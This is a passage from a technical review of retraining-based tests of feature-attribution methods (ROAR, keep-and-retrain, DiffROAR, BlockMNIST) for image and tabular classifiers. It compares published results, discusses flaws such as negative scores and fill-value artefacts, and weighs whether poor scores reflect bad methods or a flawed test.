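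Which test gave the right answer depends on what "important" should mean. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, argue that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relationship with the label. They worry that a doctor who sees a high score for the patient's sex might wrongly conclude that sex affects the disease, when the model was only using sex to correct for different baselines in men and women. By that standard the deletion test is wrong, and Haufe and colleagues list it among the procedures that credit suppressor variables. But if the aim is to describe the original model faithfully, a method is right to give suppressors a high score.

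Retraining does not reliably remove the credit for suppressors either. In the three-feature example, deleting $x_3$ still lowers the score by 10 points after retraining, although $x_3$ alone carries no information about the label. ROAR gave the uninformative features no credit in the 16-feature experiment because the remaining features could replace them, which won't be true of every data set.

### Experiments that separate the causes

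Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object to how Hooker and colleagues framed the problem. They argue that, for a particular trained model, replacing the features is clearly what changed the prediction and caused the drop. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model.

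They still think unfamiliar inputs are a problem, but for another reason. If a language model is trained to label single words as positive or negative, replacing the word with a [MASK] token produces an input that never occurred in training, so the model can't have learned from the data how to respond. Its response depends largely on chance factors such as the random starting weights. People expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned, and a score based on this response does not.

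Experiments by Hase and colleagues come close to separating the causes. They took language models trained on ordinary sentences, deleted 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and compared different ways of removing the same tokens, such as inserting [MASK] tokens or setting the tokens' internal representations to zero. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, BERT, a widely used model, lost up to 10.45 points more with zeros than with [MASK] tokens. The same words were missing in both cases, so the extra loss must come from the fill value.

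They then trained new BERT models on SNLI, a data set of sentence pairs, showing them each example both intact and with most of its tokens missing. Accuracy on the inputs with missing tokens rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between the ways of removing tokens almost disappeared. We would expect this if the original models had lost much of that accuracy by reacting to the fill value. If the new models had only learned to make better use of the remaining words, the choice of fill value should still have mattered.

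The most relevant evidence for images comes from *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, in which Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out square patches of ImageNet photographs and recorded how a ResNet-50's predictions changed. With parts of a picture of a flatworm missing, the network classified it as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on the patches removed. Over many images, its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as mazes, crosswords and cartons, because it was classifying the pattern of black squares. A loss of relevant information doesn't easily explain this shift, since it happened even when the least prominent patches were removed first.

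For comparison, Jain and colleagues used a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes them as a set. Patches can be left out of the set, so no fill value is needed. With patches missing, the transformer's prediction usually stayed the same or changed to a sensible alternative, such as "sea slug" for the flatworm.

They then retrained both networks with half of the patches removed at random. The ResNet became much better at keeping its original prediction when patches were missing, whereas the transformer hardly changed. This suggests that the ResNet improved mostly by learning to tolerate black squares. If retraining helped much by teaching a network to use neglected parts of the image, the transformer should have improved too.

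Another experiment by Jain and colleagues shows how such artefacts can hide the difference between good and bad attributions. They ranked patches with LIME, a method that switches parts of an image on and off many times and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. They ran a deletion test on a ResNet and a transformer, using four rankings for each: one computed for the network itself, one for a copy trained from a different random start, one for the other type of network, and a random one. On the ResNet, deleting patches changed the predictions at about the same rate whichever ranking was used. On the transformer, the ranking made for that network was clearly the best, followed by the one made for its copy.

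These results support Hooker and colleagues' suspicion that holes alone can ruin a deletion test on a ResNet, but we can't use them to divide the 63 points recovered on ImageNet by cause. Jain and colleagues removed whole patches instead of single pixels, retrained with half of the image missing instead of nine-tenths, and measured how often predictions changed rather than accuracy. Some of the transformer's advantage comes from its design, since it did better than the ResNet even when they blacked out its patches instead of dropping them. Like Hase and colleagues, they also retrained on randomly chosen deletions, so their results can't show how much a network gains from clues in the holes that an attribution method leaves.

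## Which methods passed the test, and which scored worse than chance?

In Hooker and colleagues' 2019 experiment, only two closely related methods clearly passed ROAR. The experiment compared 18 rankings on ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food 101, including three base methods (the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop), the same three inside each of the wrappers SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, and the two controls. Each wrapper combined the maps from 15 noisy copies of an image. The researchers tuned the training settings once for each dataset and used them for every ranking.

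The table gives the average accuracy of the retrained networks at 90% deletion, where lower is better for the method.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Intact images* | 76.68% | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94% | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradient | 66.75% | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% | 80.87% |
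| Guided Backprop | 70.38% | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad, gradient | 70.10% | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | 69.77% | 64.54% | 82.90% |
| SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop | 64.93% | 47.71% | 69.19% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, gradient | 11.09% | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Integrated Gradients | 29.41% | 14.93% | 27.81% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Guided Backprop | 15.53% | 5.21% | 24.95% |
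| VarGrad, gradient | 10.41% | 9.23% | 15.69% |
| VarGrad, Integrated Gradients | 25.25% | 16.43% | 25.15% |
| VarGrad, Guided Backprop | 14.93% | 5.20% | 23.88% |

### The base methods

With nine-tenths of the pixels deleted, all three base methods did worse than random deletion on every data set. They also did worse than the Sobel filter. They trailed random deletion by 3 to 7 points on ImageNet and by 18 to 22 on Birdsnap. On Birdsnap, deleting the pixels that Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy by only about 6 points, while deleting pixels at random lowered it by more than 28.

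The ranking of the three base methods varied with the dataset and with how much was deleted. The gradient did best on ImageNet and Birdsnap, and Guided Backprop did best on Food 101. On ImageNet, Guided Backprop was the best of the three at 10% deletion and the worst at 90%.

In an early version of the paper, Hooker and colleagues wrote that the base methods did worse than random at every deletion level, but three of their 45 comparisons contradict this, all for Guided Backprop at 10% deletion. It left an accuracy of 72.29% on ImageNet, against 72.65% for random deletion, 58.47% against 60.11% on Birdsnap, and 80.06% against 80.66% on Food 101. The differences are small, but they all favor Guided Backprop, so its highest scores probably mark pixels that matter slightly more than average. The advantage was gone by 30% deletion.

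With Guided Backprop on Birdsnap, accuracy rose from 55.47% with half of the pixels deleted to 59.76% with nine-tenths deleted. Both levels use the same ranking, so the rise can't come from extra image content. Either the emptier images were easier to learn from, or the networks used the pattern of deleted pixels as a clue.

### What the wrappers changed

SmoothGrad needs 15 times as much computation as a single map, and it made the results worse for two of the base methods. At 90% deletion, applying it to the gradient or Integrated Gradients raised the retrained accuracy by 2 to 9 points. The most extreme case was Birdsnap at 50% deletion. Networks retrained without the half of each photograph that SmoothGrad with Integrated Gradients ranked highest reached 66.65% accuracy, the same as on intact photographs.

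SmoothGrad improved Guided Backprop's result at every deletion level on every data set, by 5 to 12 points at 90% deletion. Hooker and colleagues' conclusion that SmoothGrad is no better than a single map and sometimes worse is therefore too harsh for Guided Backprop. The combination beat random deletion at 10% and 30% on all three data sets, but did worse than random at 70% and 90%.

SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random deletion in all 90 comparisons. Each was combined with three base methods and tested at five deletion levels on three data sets. Applied to the plain gradient on ImageNet, they reduced accuracy to 11.09% and 10.41%, more than 50 points below the random baseline. The lead appeared after far fewer deletions on some data sets than on others. Deleting the top 10% of pixels lowered accuracy by 24 to 28 points on Birdsnap but only 5 to 7 on Food 101. One plausible reason is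 that a bird often takes up a small part of the picture, while a plate of food fills most of it.

The two wrappers, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, scored almost the same. A pixel's SmoothGrad-Squared score is its VarGrad score plus the square of its SmoothGrad score, and Hooker and colleagues suggest that the wrappers may match because the squared SmoothGrad term is close to zero. With Guided Backprop on Birdsnap at 90% deletion, their accuracies after retraining differed by only 0.01 points. But with the gradient on Food 101 at 70% deletion, accuracy was 38.88% for SmoothGrad-Squared and 52.05% for VarGrad, so the squared term must sometimes affect the ranking of pixels.

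The relation also helps explain how SmoothGrad can fail on the same noisy maps that VarGrad uses successfully. SmoothGrad averages out the variation between copies, which is what VarGrad measures. Squaring the scores of a single map without added noise brought only a small gain, so squaring can't account for the whole difference.

The successful wrappers' results still depended on the base method. At 90% deletion, the gradient was the best base method on ImageNet and Food 101, and Guided Backprop was the best on Birdsnap. On Food 101, however, Guided Backprop did better than the gradient at 30% deletion, where the versions built on it reduced accuracy after retraining to about 73%, compared with about 76% for those built on the gradient.

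In Hooker and colleagues' example pictures, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad removed whole objects. One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper suspected that this explained the two methods' success, and asked for a test of Grad-CAM, whose coarse maps should also remove whole objects. Another reviewer worried that ROAR might be biased towards either coarse or fine maps, and recommended an experiment to check. The published paper did not include a coarse method.

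### Later tests on images

Other researchers soon tested Grad-CAM with ROAR, but on much less data. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues, 2019) used a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, whose pictures measure only 32 × 32 pixels, and a ResNet-50 on Birdsnap. It compared eight methods at five deletion levels, with three training runs each. This required 120 networks per data set, so the paper left out ImageNet. Sarpong and Commey attribute the small scale of most ROAR experiments to the amount of computation retraining takes.

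Their own method, PruneGrad, simplifies the network separately for each image. It estimates how much the output would change if a unit were switched off, using the unit's activation $n_i$ multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to it:

$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial n_i}\, n_i\right|$$

It then removes the units with the lowest values and takes the gradient of the remaining network. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, about 70% of the units could be removed before the output changed by 15%. A variant called PruneGrad-Mid takes the gradient at a late layer instead of at the pixels, then enlarges the resulting small map to the size of the image, as Grad-CAM does.

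Grad-CAM, PruneGrad and PruneGrad-Mid lowered retrained accuracy far more than the other methods on both data sets. Deleting the pixels ranked highest by the gradient, by Integrated Gradients or by the gradient multiplied by the pixel values left the object recognisable. Deleting those ranked highest by Guided Backprop or its stricter variant, RectGrad, mostly removed edges and also left the object recognisable. Random deletion was not among the eight methods, so the comparison can't show whether any scored worse than chance.

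Only PruneGrad-Mid beat Grad-CAM. PruneGrad's maps are more detailed than Grad-CAM's, but Khakzar and colleagues think the detail hurt PruneGrad's scores, because a grainy map leaves parts of the object visible between the deleted pixels. A smooth, enlarged map like Grad-CAM's covers the object completely.

Smoothness can't be the whole explanation, however. Khakzar and colleagues also varied how much of the network they pruned, keeping the maps at the same fine resolution without enlarging or smoothing them. The unpruned gradient scored poorly, and the results improved with more pruning but got worse again when they pruned 95% of the units. ROAR scores therefore also depended on which features the maps highlighted.

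A more direct test of smoothness comes from *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, which introduced a method called InputIBA. InputIBA adds noise to as much of the image as it can while keeping the network's prediction, and the parts that must stay clear count as important. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, where Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and DeepSHAP had no effect below 70% deletion, four other methods did lower accuracy:

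- InputIBA.
- IBA, an older version that adds the noise inside the network.
- Grad-CAM.
- Extremal Perturbations, which searches for a smooth region of the image that is enough for the prediction.

Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbations did slightly better than the other two. When the researchers smoothed InputIBA's maps and repeated the test, the gap closed. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so this is good evidence that a method can score better under ROAR just because its maps are smoother. The effect was small compared with the difference in scores between the two groups. It could change the ranking of good methods with similar scores, but it does not show that Integrated Gradients failed only because its maps are speckled.

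Another method that covers the inside of objects also did well. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, started from the fact that the output of a ReLU network splits exactly into two parts:

$$f(x) = \nabla_x f(x)\cdot x + \nabla_b f(x)\cdot b$$

Here $b$ contains the network's bias terms, the constants added at each unit. Methods that use only the gradient at the pixels ignore the second part. Srinivas and Fleuret's method, FullGrad, turns the second part into maps for every convolutional layer. It takes absolute values, enlarges the maps to the size of the image, and adds them to a map of the first part.

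The FullGrad paper ran ROAR three times with a nine-layer network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of tiny photographs. Deleting the pixels that FullGrad ranked highest lowered accuracy more than deleting those chosen by Grad-CAM, the gradient, Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad-Squared. However, this result depended on taking the absolute values of the maps. Without that step, FullGrad did worse under ROAR but better on another test, which turns a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels. The 8-to-3 test needs the sign of each score, because some pixels count for one digit and against the other. A ROAR result therefore applies to a method together with its processing steps.

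Researchers still use ROAR to compare new methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) changes the path that Integrated Gradients follows from the black baseline to the image. The usual path brightens the whole image evenly. The new path uses singular value decomposition, which splits the image into a sum of simple patterns ordered by how much each contributes. It adds the broad shapes first and the fine texture last, so that noisy gradients caused by the texture have less effect on the total.

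On CIFAR-10, deleting half of the pixels in the order given by this method reduced retrained accuracy to about 30%, compared with 10% for guessing. Its area under the ROAR curve was the lowest of all the methods compared, most of which were other variants of Integrated Gradients. In the InputIBA experiment, deleting half of the pixels in the order given by standard Integrated Gradients had no effect, so changing only the path made a large difference, although the two studies trained their networks separately. Kim and colleagues used ROAR only on CIFAR-10. On larger photographs they relied mainly on tests without retraining, and their method did not always score best. On cat and dog pictures classified by a ResNet18, a variant that starts from a blurred image scored 0.546 on their main measure, compared with 0.521 for their method.

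### Tables of data

The large differences between methods disappear when the input is a table. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* compares Integrated Gradients with Kernel SHAP, which estimates a feature's average contribution to the prediction over all the orders in which the features could be added. One model predicted house prices in Bangalore, and the other predicted the invariant mass of two electrons from 16 measurements made at CERN. The researchers trained new models after deleting 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the features, with five repetitions.

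The two methods gave similar results on both data sets, as they had in the tests without retraining. Surprisingly, prediction error rose in almost a straight line from the model with every feature to the model with none, so deleting the features ranked highest did about as much damage as deleting those ranked lower. The researchers suggested that either both methods had failed to find the important features or the remaining features could replace most of those deleted. The second explanation seems likely for the CERN data, where only 8 of the 16 measurements are independent and the rest can be calculated from them.

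*AGOP-IxG* reports similar results for five methods on two other tabular datasets. Adult Income has 104 columns describing people whose income the model classifies as high or low. Credit Default has 23 columns describing bank customers who may or may not repay a debt. The table below shows average accuracies, calculated by dividing the study's areas under the curve (averaged over four random seeds) by 0.5, the width of the deletion range.

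| Method | Adult Income | Credit Default |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 78.8% | 76.3% |
| Input × Gradient | 78.8% | 76.7% |
| LIME | 79.0% | 74.9% |
| SHAP | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| AGOP-IxG | 80.1% | 75.7% |

The best and worst methods are less than 2 points apart on each dataset, and the ranking differs between the two. Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient rank first and second on Adult Income but fourth and last on Credit Default. The rank correlation is −0.5, so methods that ranked higher on one dataset tended to rank lower on the other.

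Accuracy is also an insensitive measure for the Credit Default data. About 78% of the customers repaid, so a model that always predicts repayment would match the original model, which reached 77.4% using every column. Because the columns add so little to accuracy, the change in accuracy after removing some of them is weak evidence of how good a ranking is.

The same five methods were easier to tell apart on artificial data with known answers. In a task where the label depended on products of columns, LIME's scores had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the true importances, while the other methods reached between 0.43 and 0.53. Yet LIME had the best ROAR result on Credit Default. The two results are compatible because the artificial test scored the explanation of each row, which ROAR can't do when it uses a single averaged ranking.

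### How far the rankings agree

The studies on photographs agree about which methods do badly, as far as they overlap.

| Study | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop | SmoothGrad-Squared | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooker and colleagues | worse than random | worse than random | worse than random above 10% | far better than random | not tested |
| Srinivas and Fleuret | behind FullGrad | behind FullGrad | not tested | behind FullGrad | behind FullGrad |
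| Khakzar and colleagues | poor | poor | poor | not tested | good |
| *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* | not tested | poor | poor | not tested | good |

The closest thing to a replication is on Birdsnap, where Hooker et al. and Khakzar et al. both used a ResNet-50 and found that the three base methods did badly. The good results for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10 are less independent than they look, because several researchers worked on both studies.

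There is much less agreement about which method is best. FullGrad, PruneGrad-Mid and Spectral Integrated Gradients each came first in the study that introduced them, but none of these studies tested either of the other two. People who propose a method have good reason to choose its settings carefully, and may take less care with the settings of its rivals. Results in which a new method did poorly are easier to trust. InputIBA came slightly behind Grad-CAM in its own study, and AGOP-IxG came last on Adult Income.

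The results also don't carry over from photographs to tables. Integrated Gradients failed in every photographic study that compared it with random deletion or with Grad-CAM-like maps, but it matched Kernel SHAP on house prices and narrowly came first on Adult Income. The ImageNet results are therefore not grounds for ruling it out on tabular data, such as customer records.

Even on one data set, the order of the methods can depend on which features are deleted first. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports that some methods score well under ROAR when the most relevant features are deleted first and badly when the least relevant are, or vice versa. A method that ranked every pixel correctly should do well in both cases.

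## Do the poor scores show bad methods or a flawed test?

Both explanations are partly right. ROAR, as Hooker and colleagues ran it, handles negative scores badly, which is enough to move several methods from slightly better than random deletion to slightly worse. It may also favour maps that mark compact areas, regardless of what those maps reveal about the network. But plain gradients also do badly in experiments where the sign of the scores has no effect, including one where the researchers knew which half of each image was informative.

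### How negative scores survive deletion

ROAR deletes pixels from the highest score down, so it deletes pixels with large negative scores last. Cai and colleagues call this the sign issue. A large negative score often means that a pixel counts as evidence for another class. Such pixels are still informative, and at 90% deletion they may be most of what the new network has to learn from.

Cai and colleagues also present a theorem that deletion can make such a feature more informative about the correct class. In an invented example, 1,000 photographs are divided equally among ten classes, including buses and lorries. Large wheels are visible in 100 of the photographs, 30 of buses and 70 of lorries, and the network has learned to treat them as evidence for "lorry". ROAR deletes the wheels from pictures of lorries, where they get a high positive score, but leaves them in pictures of buses, where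 they count against the correct class and get a negative score.

| | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Buses with visible wheels | 30 | 30 |
| Lorries with visible wheels | 70 | 0 |
| Chance that an image with visible wheels shows a bus | 30% | 100% |
| Information about whether an image shows a bus | 0.026 bits | 0.106 bits |

The last row follows from the formula for mutual information. Deletion doesn't change the labels, so the uncertainty about whether an image shows a bus is 0.469 bits in both columns. Knowing whether wheels are visible reduces it to 0.443 bits before deletion and 0.363 bits afterwards. The new network can learn that wheels mean "bus", the opposite of what the original network learned. The extra information comes from where the deletions fall, not from the photographs, so this problem overlaps with the problem of label clues in the mask.

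The theorem doesn't hold in every case, because its proof relies on a first-order approximation. If 1 of the 100 images with wheels showed a bus and 99 showed lorries, deletion would lower the information from about 0.011 to 0.003 bits, because it would remove wheels that had been useful mainly for ruling out buses. Deletion is certain to raise the information if the feature is at least as common in the class in question as in the other classes, as it is in the main example.

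When Cai and colleagues used Integrated Gradients scores to delete 90% of the pixels in a 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the remaining negative pixels formed a 1. What remained of a 9 formed a 4. A person might misread these digits, but a new network can learn that a 1 left over in this way belongs to the class "7".

Even a feature that supports the correct class can get a negative score. Many classifiers turn raw class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials for all classes. Suppose the correct class has a raw score of 3 and the only other class has a raw score of 0, so the correct class has a probability of 95%. If another feature adds 0.5 to the correct class's score and 2 to the other's, the correct class's probability falls to 82% even though its raw score has risen. A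 method that explains the probability will correctly give that feature a negative score. Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor. This argument doesn't apply to methods that explain the raw score.

Some researchers doubted retraining much earlier. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) compared explanation methods for tree-based models on 21 measures. It left out all measures based on retraining, on the grounds that they are informative but can mislead in some situations. Cai and colleagues say their theorem extends a concern that the same project raised about two-class models to models with many classes.

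### Ranking by magnitude

One remedy is to rank pixels by the size of their scores and ignore the sign. Hooker and colleagues had already tried this in a 2019 appendix. They squared each score before ranking, which gives the same order as taking the absolute value. All three base methods improved to slightly better than random deletion. Guided Backprop improved most, with retrained accuracy at 90% deletion falling by a further 8.43 points.

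This result weakens the best-known claim about ROAR, that popular methods do worse than chance. The claim holds when features are ranked by signed scores, but ranking them by the size of the scores, ignoring sign, did slightly better than chance. Hooker and colleagues similarly concluded that a negative signal may matter as much to a prediction as a positive one.

It also limits how much the sign issue can explain, because SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad beat random deletion by far more than squaring alone did.

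Cai and colleagues tested magnitude ranking on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a collection of larger photographs in ten classes. To save time, they retrained only the network's last layer, so the accuracies below are much lower than those from full retraining. They deleted 90% of the pixels. Lower accuracy after deletion is a better result for the method.

| Data set | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
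|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 32.87% | 22.07% | 23.05% | 11.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.12% | 20.04% | 20.30% | 19.65% |
| STL-10 | 15.30% | 13.20% | 14.50% | 13.16% |

On MNIST, magnitude ranking clearly worked. The 11.35% for Integrated Gradients is what a classifier would score by always answering "1", since 1,135 of the 10,000 test images show that digit. The methods also beat random deletion on STL-10, though by 2 points or less. None of them beat it on CIFAR-10, but that is weak evidence against the methods. Random deletion had already reduced accuracy to 19%, and guessing gives 10%, so there was little room for a good ranking to do better.

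Results were clearer on larger networks, but they depended on the type of network. Cai and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and with Swin-T, a vision transformer. With half of the pixels deleted, the ResNet's accuracy was 38.11% for random deletion and 20.94% for Integrated Gradients. The transformer's was 45.39% for random deletion and 47.98% for Integrated Gradients, so the method did worse than random deletion even when using the absolute values of its scores. SmoothGrad lowered accuracy by about 20 points more than random deletion on both networks.

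Cai and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure on the transformer. The class score may stay flat along most of the path from the baseline to the image, in which case the average slope reveals little. Or the effects of different features may cancel, as they do for the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = (x_1 - x_2)^2$$

At the point (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features a score of zero because their values rise together along the path and the output stays at 0. Yet setting either feature back to 0 on its own would change the output to 1. Changing the test cannot fix a ranking that misses features for this reason.

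### Keeping the top-ranked pixels

Cai and colleagues' preferred remedy is keep-and-retrain, which removes the lowest-ranked pixels first and so also avoids the leftover negative pixels. Hooker and colleagues' own results change a great deal under this test. The table gives ImageNet accuracies when only a tenth of each image remains visible. The new network gets the highest-ranked tenth under keep-and-retrain and the lowest-ranked tenth under ROAR at 90% deletion.

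| Ranking | Highest-ranked tenth visible | Lowest-ranked tenth visible |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.60% | 63.53% |
| Gradient | 67.63% | 66.75% |
| Integrated Gradients | 70.38% | 68.20% |
| Guided Backprop | 71.03% | 70.38% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, gradient | 63.25% | 11.09% |
| VarGrad, gradient | 53.38% | 10.41% |

A good method should have a high figure in the middle column and a low one in the right column. The three base methods have higher figures than random selection in both columns, so the pixels at both ends of their rankings are more useful to a new network than randomly chosen pixels. We would expect this if large positive and large negative scores both mark informative pixels, and scores near zero mark uninformative ones. The same pattern appears on Birdsnap and Food 101. This is the best evidence in the 2019 data for the sign issue, although clues in the mask could also raise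 both figures.

VarGrad on the gradient, the best method on ImageNet at 90% deletion under ROAR, falls 10 points below random selection under keep-and-retrain when 10% of pixels are kept. This is likely because VarGrad tends to mark whole objects, so its top tenth may be a compact patch that shows only part of the picture, while a random tenth is a sparse sample of the whole. But with 30% kept, VarGrad beat random selection by 69.86% to 66.98%. On Birdsnap, it did so even at 10%, by 55.03% to 37.24%.

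Hooker and colleagues suggested that keep-and-retrain results fall in a narrow range because it is easier to find pixels to preserve than to find the pixels whose loss does the most damage. This is plausible for photographs, where many different selections of pixels are enough to recognise the object.

The Birdsnap figures can be used to check Cai and colleagues' reply that mixing signed scores with magnitudes made ROAR look better at separating methods. The table shows the gap in points between the highest and lowest accuracy in each group of methods, again with a tenth of the pixels visible.

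| Methods compared | ROAR | Keep-and-retrain |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 59.8 | 17.6 |
| The 6 with signed scores | 17.3 | 12.5 |
| The 6 with magnitudes only | 11.2 | 8.1 |

Within each group, ROAR separates the methods only a little better than keep-and-retrain does. Most of its apparent advantage comes from the gap between the groups, as Cai and colleagues expected. But they attribute too much of that gap to the sign. All six methods in the bottom row combine noisy copies of the image, and squaring without noise brought only a small gain.

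Cai and colleagues then ran both tests with full retraining, using three methods with signed scores. Each figure is an average of five runs with a tenth of the pixels visible.

| Data set | Test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ROAR | 78.62% | 88.93% | 89.30% | 97.02% |
| MNIST | Keep-and-retrain | 78.62% | 94.38% | 97.34% | 98.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | ROAR | 63.34% | 74.05% | 84.16% | 79.54% |
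| CIFAR-10 | Keep-and-retrain | 63.34% | 72.58% | 83.45% | 83.86% |
| STL-10 | ROAR | 60.19% | 62.16% | 65.85% | 60.66% |
| STL-10 | Keep-and-retrain | 60.19% | 60.42% | 62.71% | 71.99% |

Under ROAR, all three methods again did worse than random deletion, though the gap for Integrated Gradients on STL-10 was within the normal variation between runs. Among the three, Integrated Gradients came last on MNIST and first on STL-10. Under keep-and-retrain, it came first on all three data sets, and on MNIST keeping a tenth of the pixels gave 98.99% accuracy, compared with 99.04% on intact images.

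Cai and colleagues take the stable order as a sign that keep-and-retrain is the better test, because the order agrees with the theory behind the methods. They expected Integrated Gradients to win because it has an explicit baseline and satisfies several axioms. This argument is partly circular. A benchmark is meant to test whether theoretically appealing methods produce good rankings, so we can't judge it by whether it confirms that they do. Integrated Gradients' failure on the transformer shows how unreliable the expectation is.

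The paper proposes a more useful check in its discussion of limitations. If a method gives its scores the right signs, the highest-ranked pixels should support the correct class better than the lowest-ranked ones, so accuracy should be higher after keep-and-retrain than after ROAR. Integrated Gradients passes on all three data sets, by 2 to 11 points. The gradient and SmoothGrad pass on MNIST but fail on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, by 1 to 3 points. On those photographs, the pixels these two methods ranked lowest were at least as useful as the ones they ranked highest.

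The two tests sometimes agree. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) compared the plain gradient with the gradient multiplied by the pixel values on CIFAR-10. It summarised each test as an area, where lower is better. The multiplied version did better on both, scoring 0.5408 against 0.5568 under ROAR and 0.4176 against 0.4455 under keep-and-retrain. Keep-and-retrain separated the two methods slightly more.

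### Comparing the top of a ranking with the bottom

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, had already turned the comparison between the two ends of a ranking into a measure, which they named DiffROAR. It asks whether pixels with large gradients matter more than pixels with small ones. Let $K_k(g)$ be the accuracy of new networks that see only the top $k$ percent of pixels as ranked by method $g$. ROAR at a deletion level of $100-k$ shows them only the bottom $k$ percent, so

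$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(g, k) = K_k(g) - A_{100-k}(g)$$

A positive value means the top-ranked pixels are more useful than the same number of bottom-ranked ones. A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative value means the bottom-ranked pixels are more useful. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the magnitude of the gradient, so a bad result can't be explained by pixels with large negative gradients being ranked last.

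The experiments tested standard networks and adversarially trained networks. Standard networks learn from ordinary images. Adversarially trained networks learn from images with tiny changes that an algorithm chose to cause mistakes, which makes the networks less prone to such mistakes. The experiments used four data sets and averaged results over five runs.

| Data set | Network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
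|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | simple network without convolutions | positive | clearly higher |
| Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes) | simple network without convolutions | about the same as random | positive |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | negative below 40% visible | positive |
| ImageNet-10 (80,000 photographs in ten broad groups) | ResNet-18 | negative below 40% visible | positive |

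For standard ResNets, the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest. The result held when Shah and colleagues changed the training settings, filled the deleted pixels with random noise instead of zeros, or took the gradient of the training loss instead of the class score. Three other architectures scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 points with a fifth of the pixels visible. Adversarial training raised these to about 15.

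Ignoring the sign may even have hurt. When Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the signed gradient, adjusted for the sign of the pixel value, a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 did better when fewer than half of the pixels were visible than it had with magnitudes. Ranking by magnitude is therefore not a general fix, and it also failed on CIFAR-10 in Cai and colleagues' experiments.

Retraining doesn't seem to cause the bad result for standard ResNets either. Without it, the pixels ranked highest for these models were still less useful than those ranked lowest, and adversarially trained ResNets still did well. Results for the simple networks were less consistent, since both the standard and the adversarially trained ones passed without retraining.

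The gains from adversarial training suggest that the poor scores are partly due to the attribution method, or at least to using it on standard networks. The test and the method were the same for both kinds of network, so if retraining tests always gave gradients bad scores, gradients should have failed on both. Shah and colleagues' example pictures fit this reading. The top-ranked 15% of pixels from an adversarially trained network showed a monkey's face or the outline of a fruit, while the top- and bottom-ranked pixels from a standard network looked much alike.

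DiffROAR equalizes the number of visible pixels but not their arrangement. If large gradients cluster together and small ones are spread over the picture, the bottom-ranked pixels may give a better view of the whole picture. This might explain part of the negative scores for standard ResNets. It doesn't easily explain the success of adversarially trained networks, whose top-ranked pixels cluster on the object.

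### An image with an empty half

Shah and colleagues didn't think DiffROAR could settle the question, because nobody knows which pixels of a photograph a network uses. They therefore built BlockMNIST, in which each image consists of two blocks stacked in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The null block contains a square pattern of lines unrelated to the label.

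Networks trained on these images reached 99.99% accuracy. When the researchers blanked out the null block, the predicted class stayed the same for almost every image, so the decisions depended on the digit, and a faithful map should highlight the signal block. The gradient highlighted both blocks for standard networks but only the digit for adversarially trained ones. The finding held for other pairs of digits and for a version with all ten. This test involves no retraining, so flaws in ROAR can't explain the result.

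Shah and colleagues suggest that the gradient marks where a digit could appear in other images as well as where it is in this one, which they call feature leakage. To test this, they made a second version of the dataset with the digit always on top. Standard networks trained on it produced maps that highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. These networks had learned to use only the top half, and their accuracy fell to about 55%, close to guessing, on images with the digit at the bottom.

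A simplified version shows how leakage can arise. Each example has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, which is also the label, and the other nine are zero. The position of the informative number varies from example to example. A model that adds up the first five numbers is always right:

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

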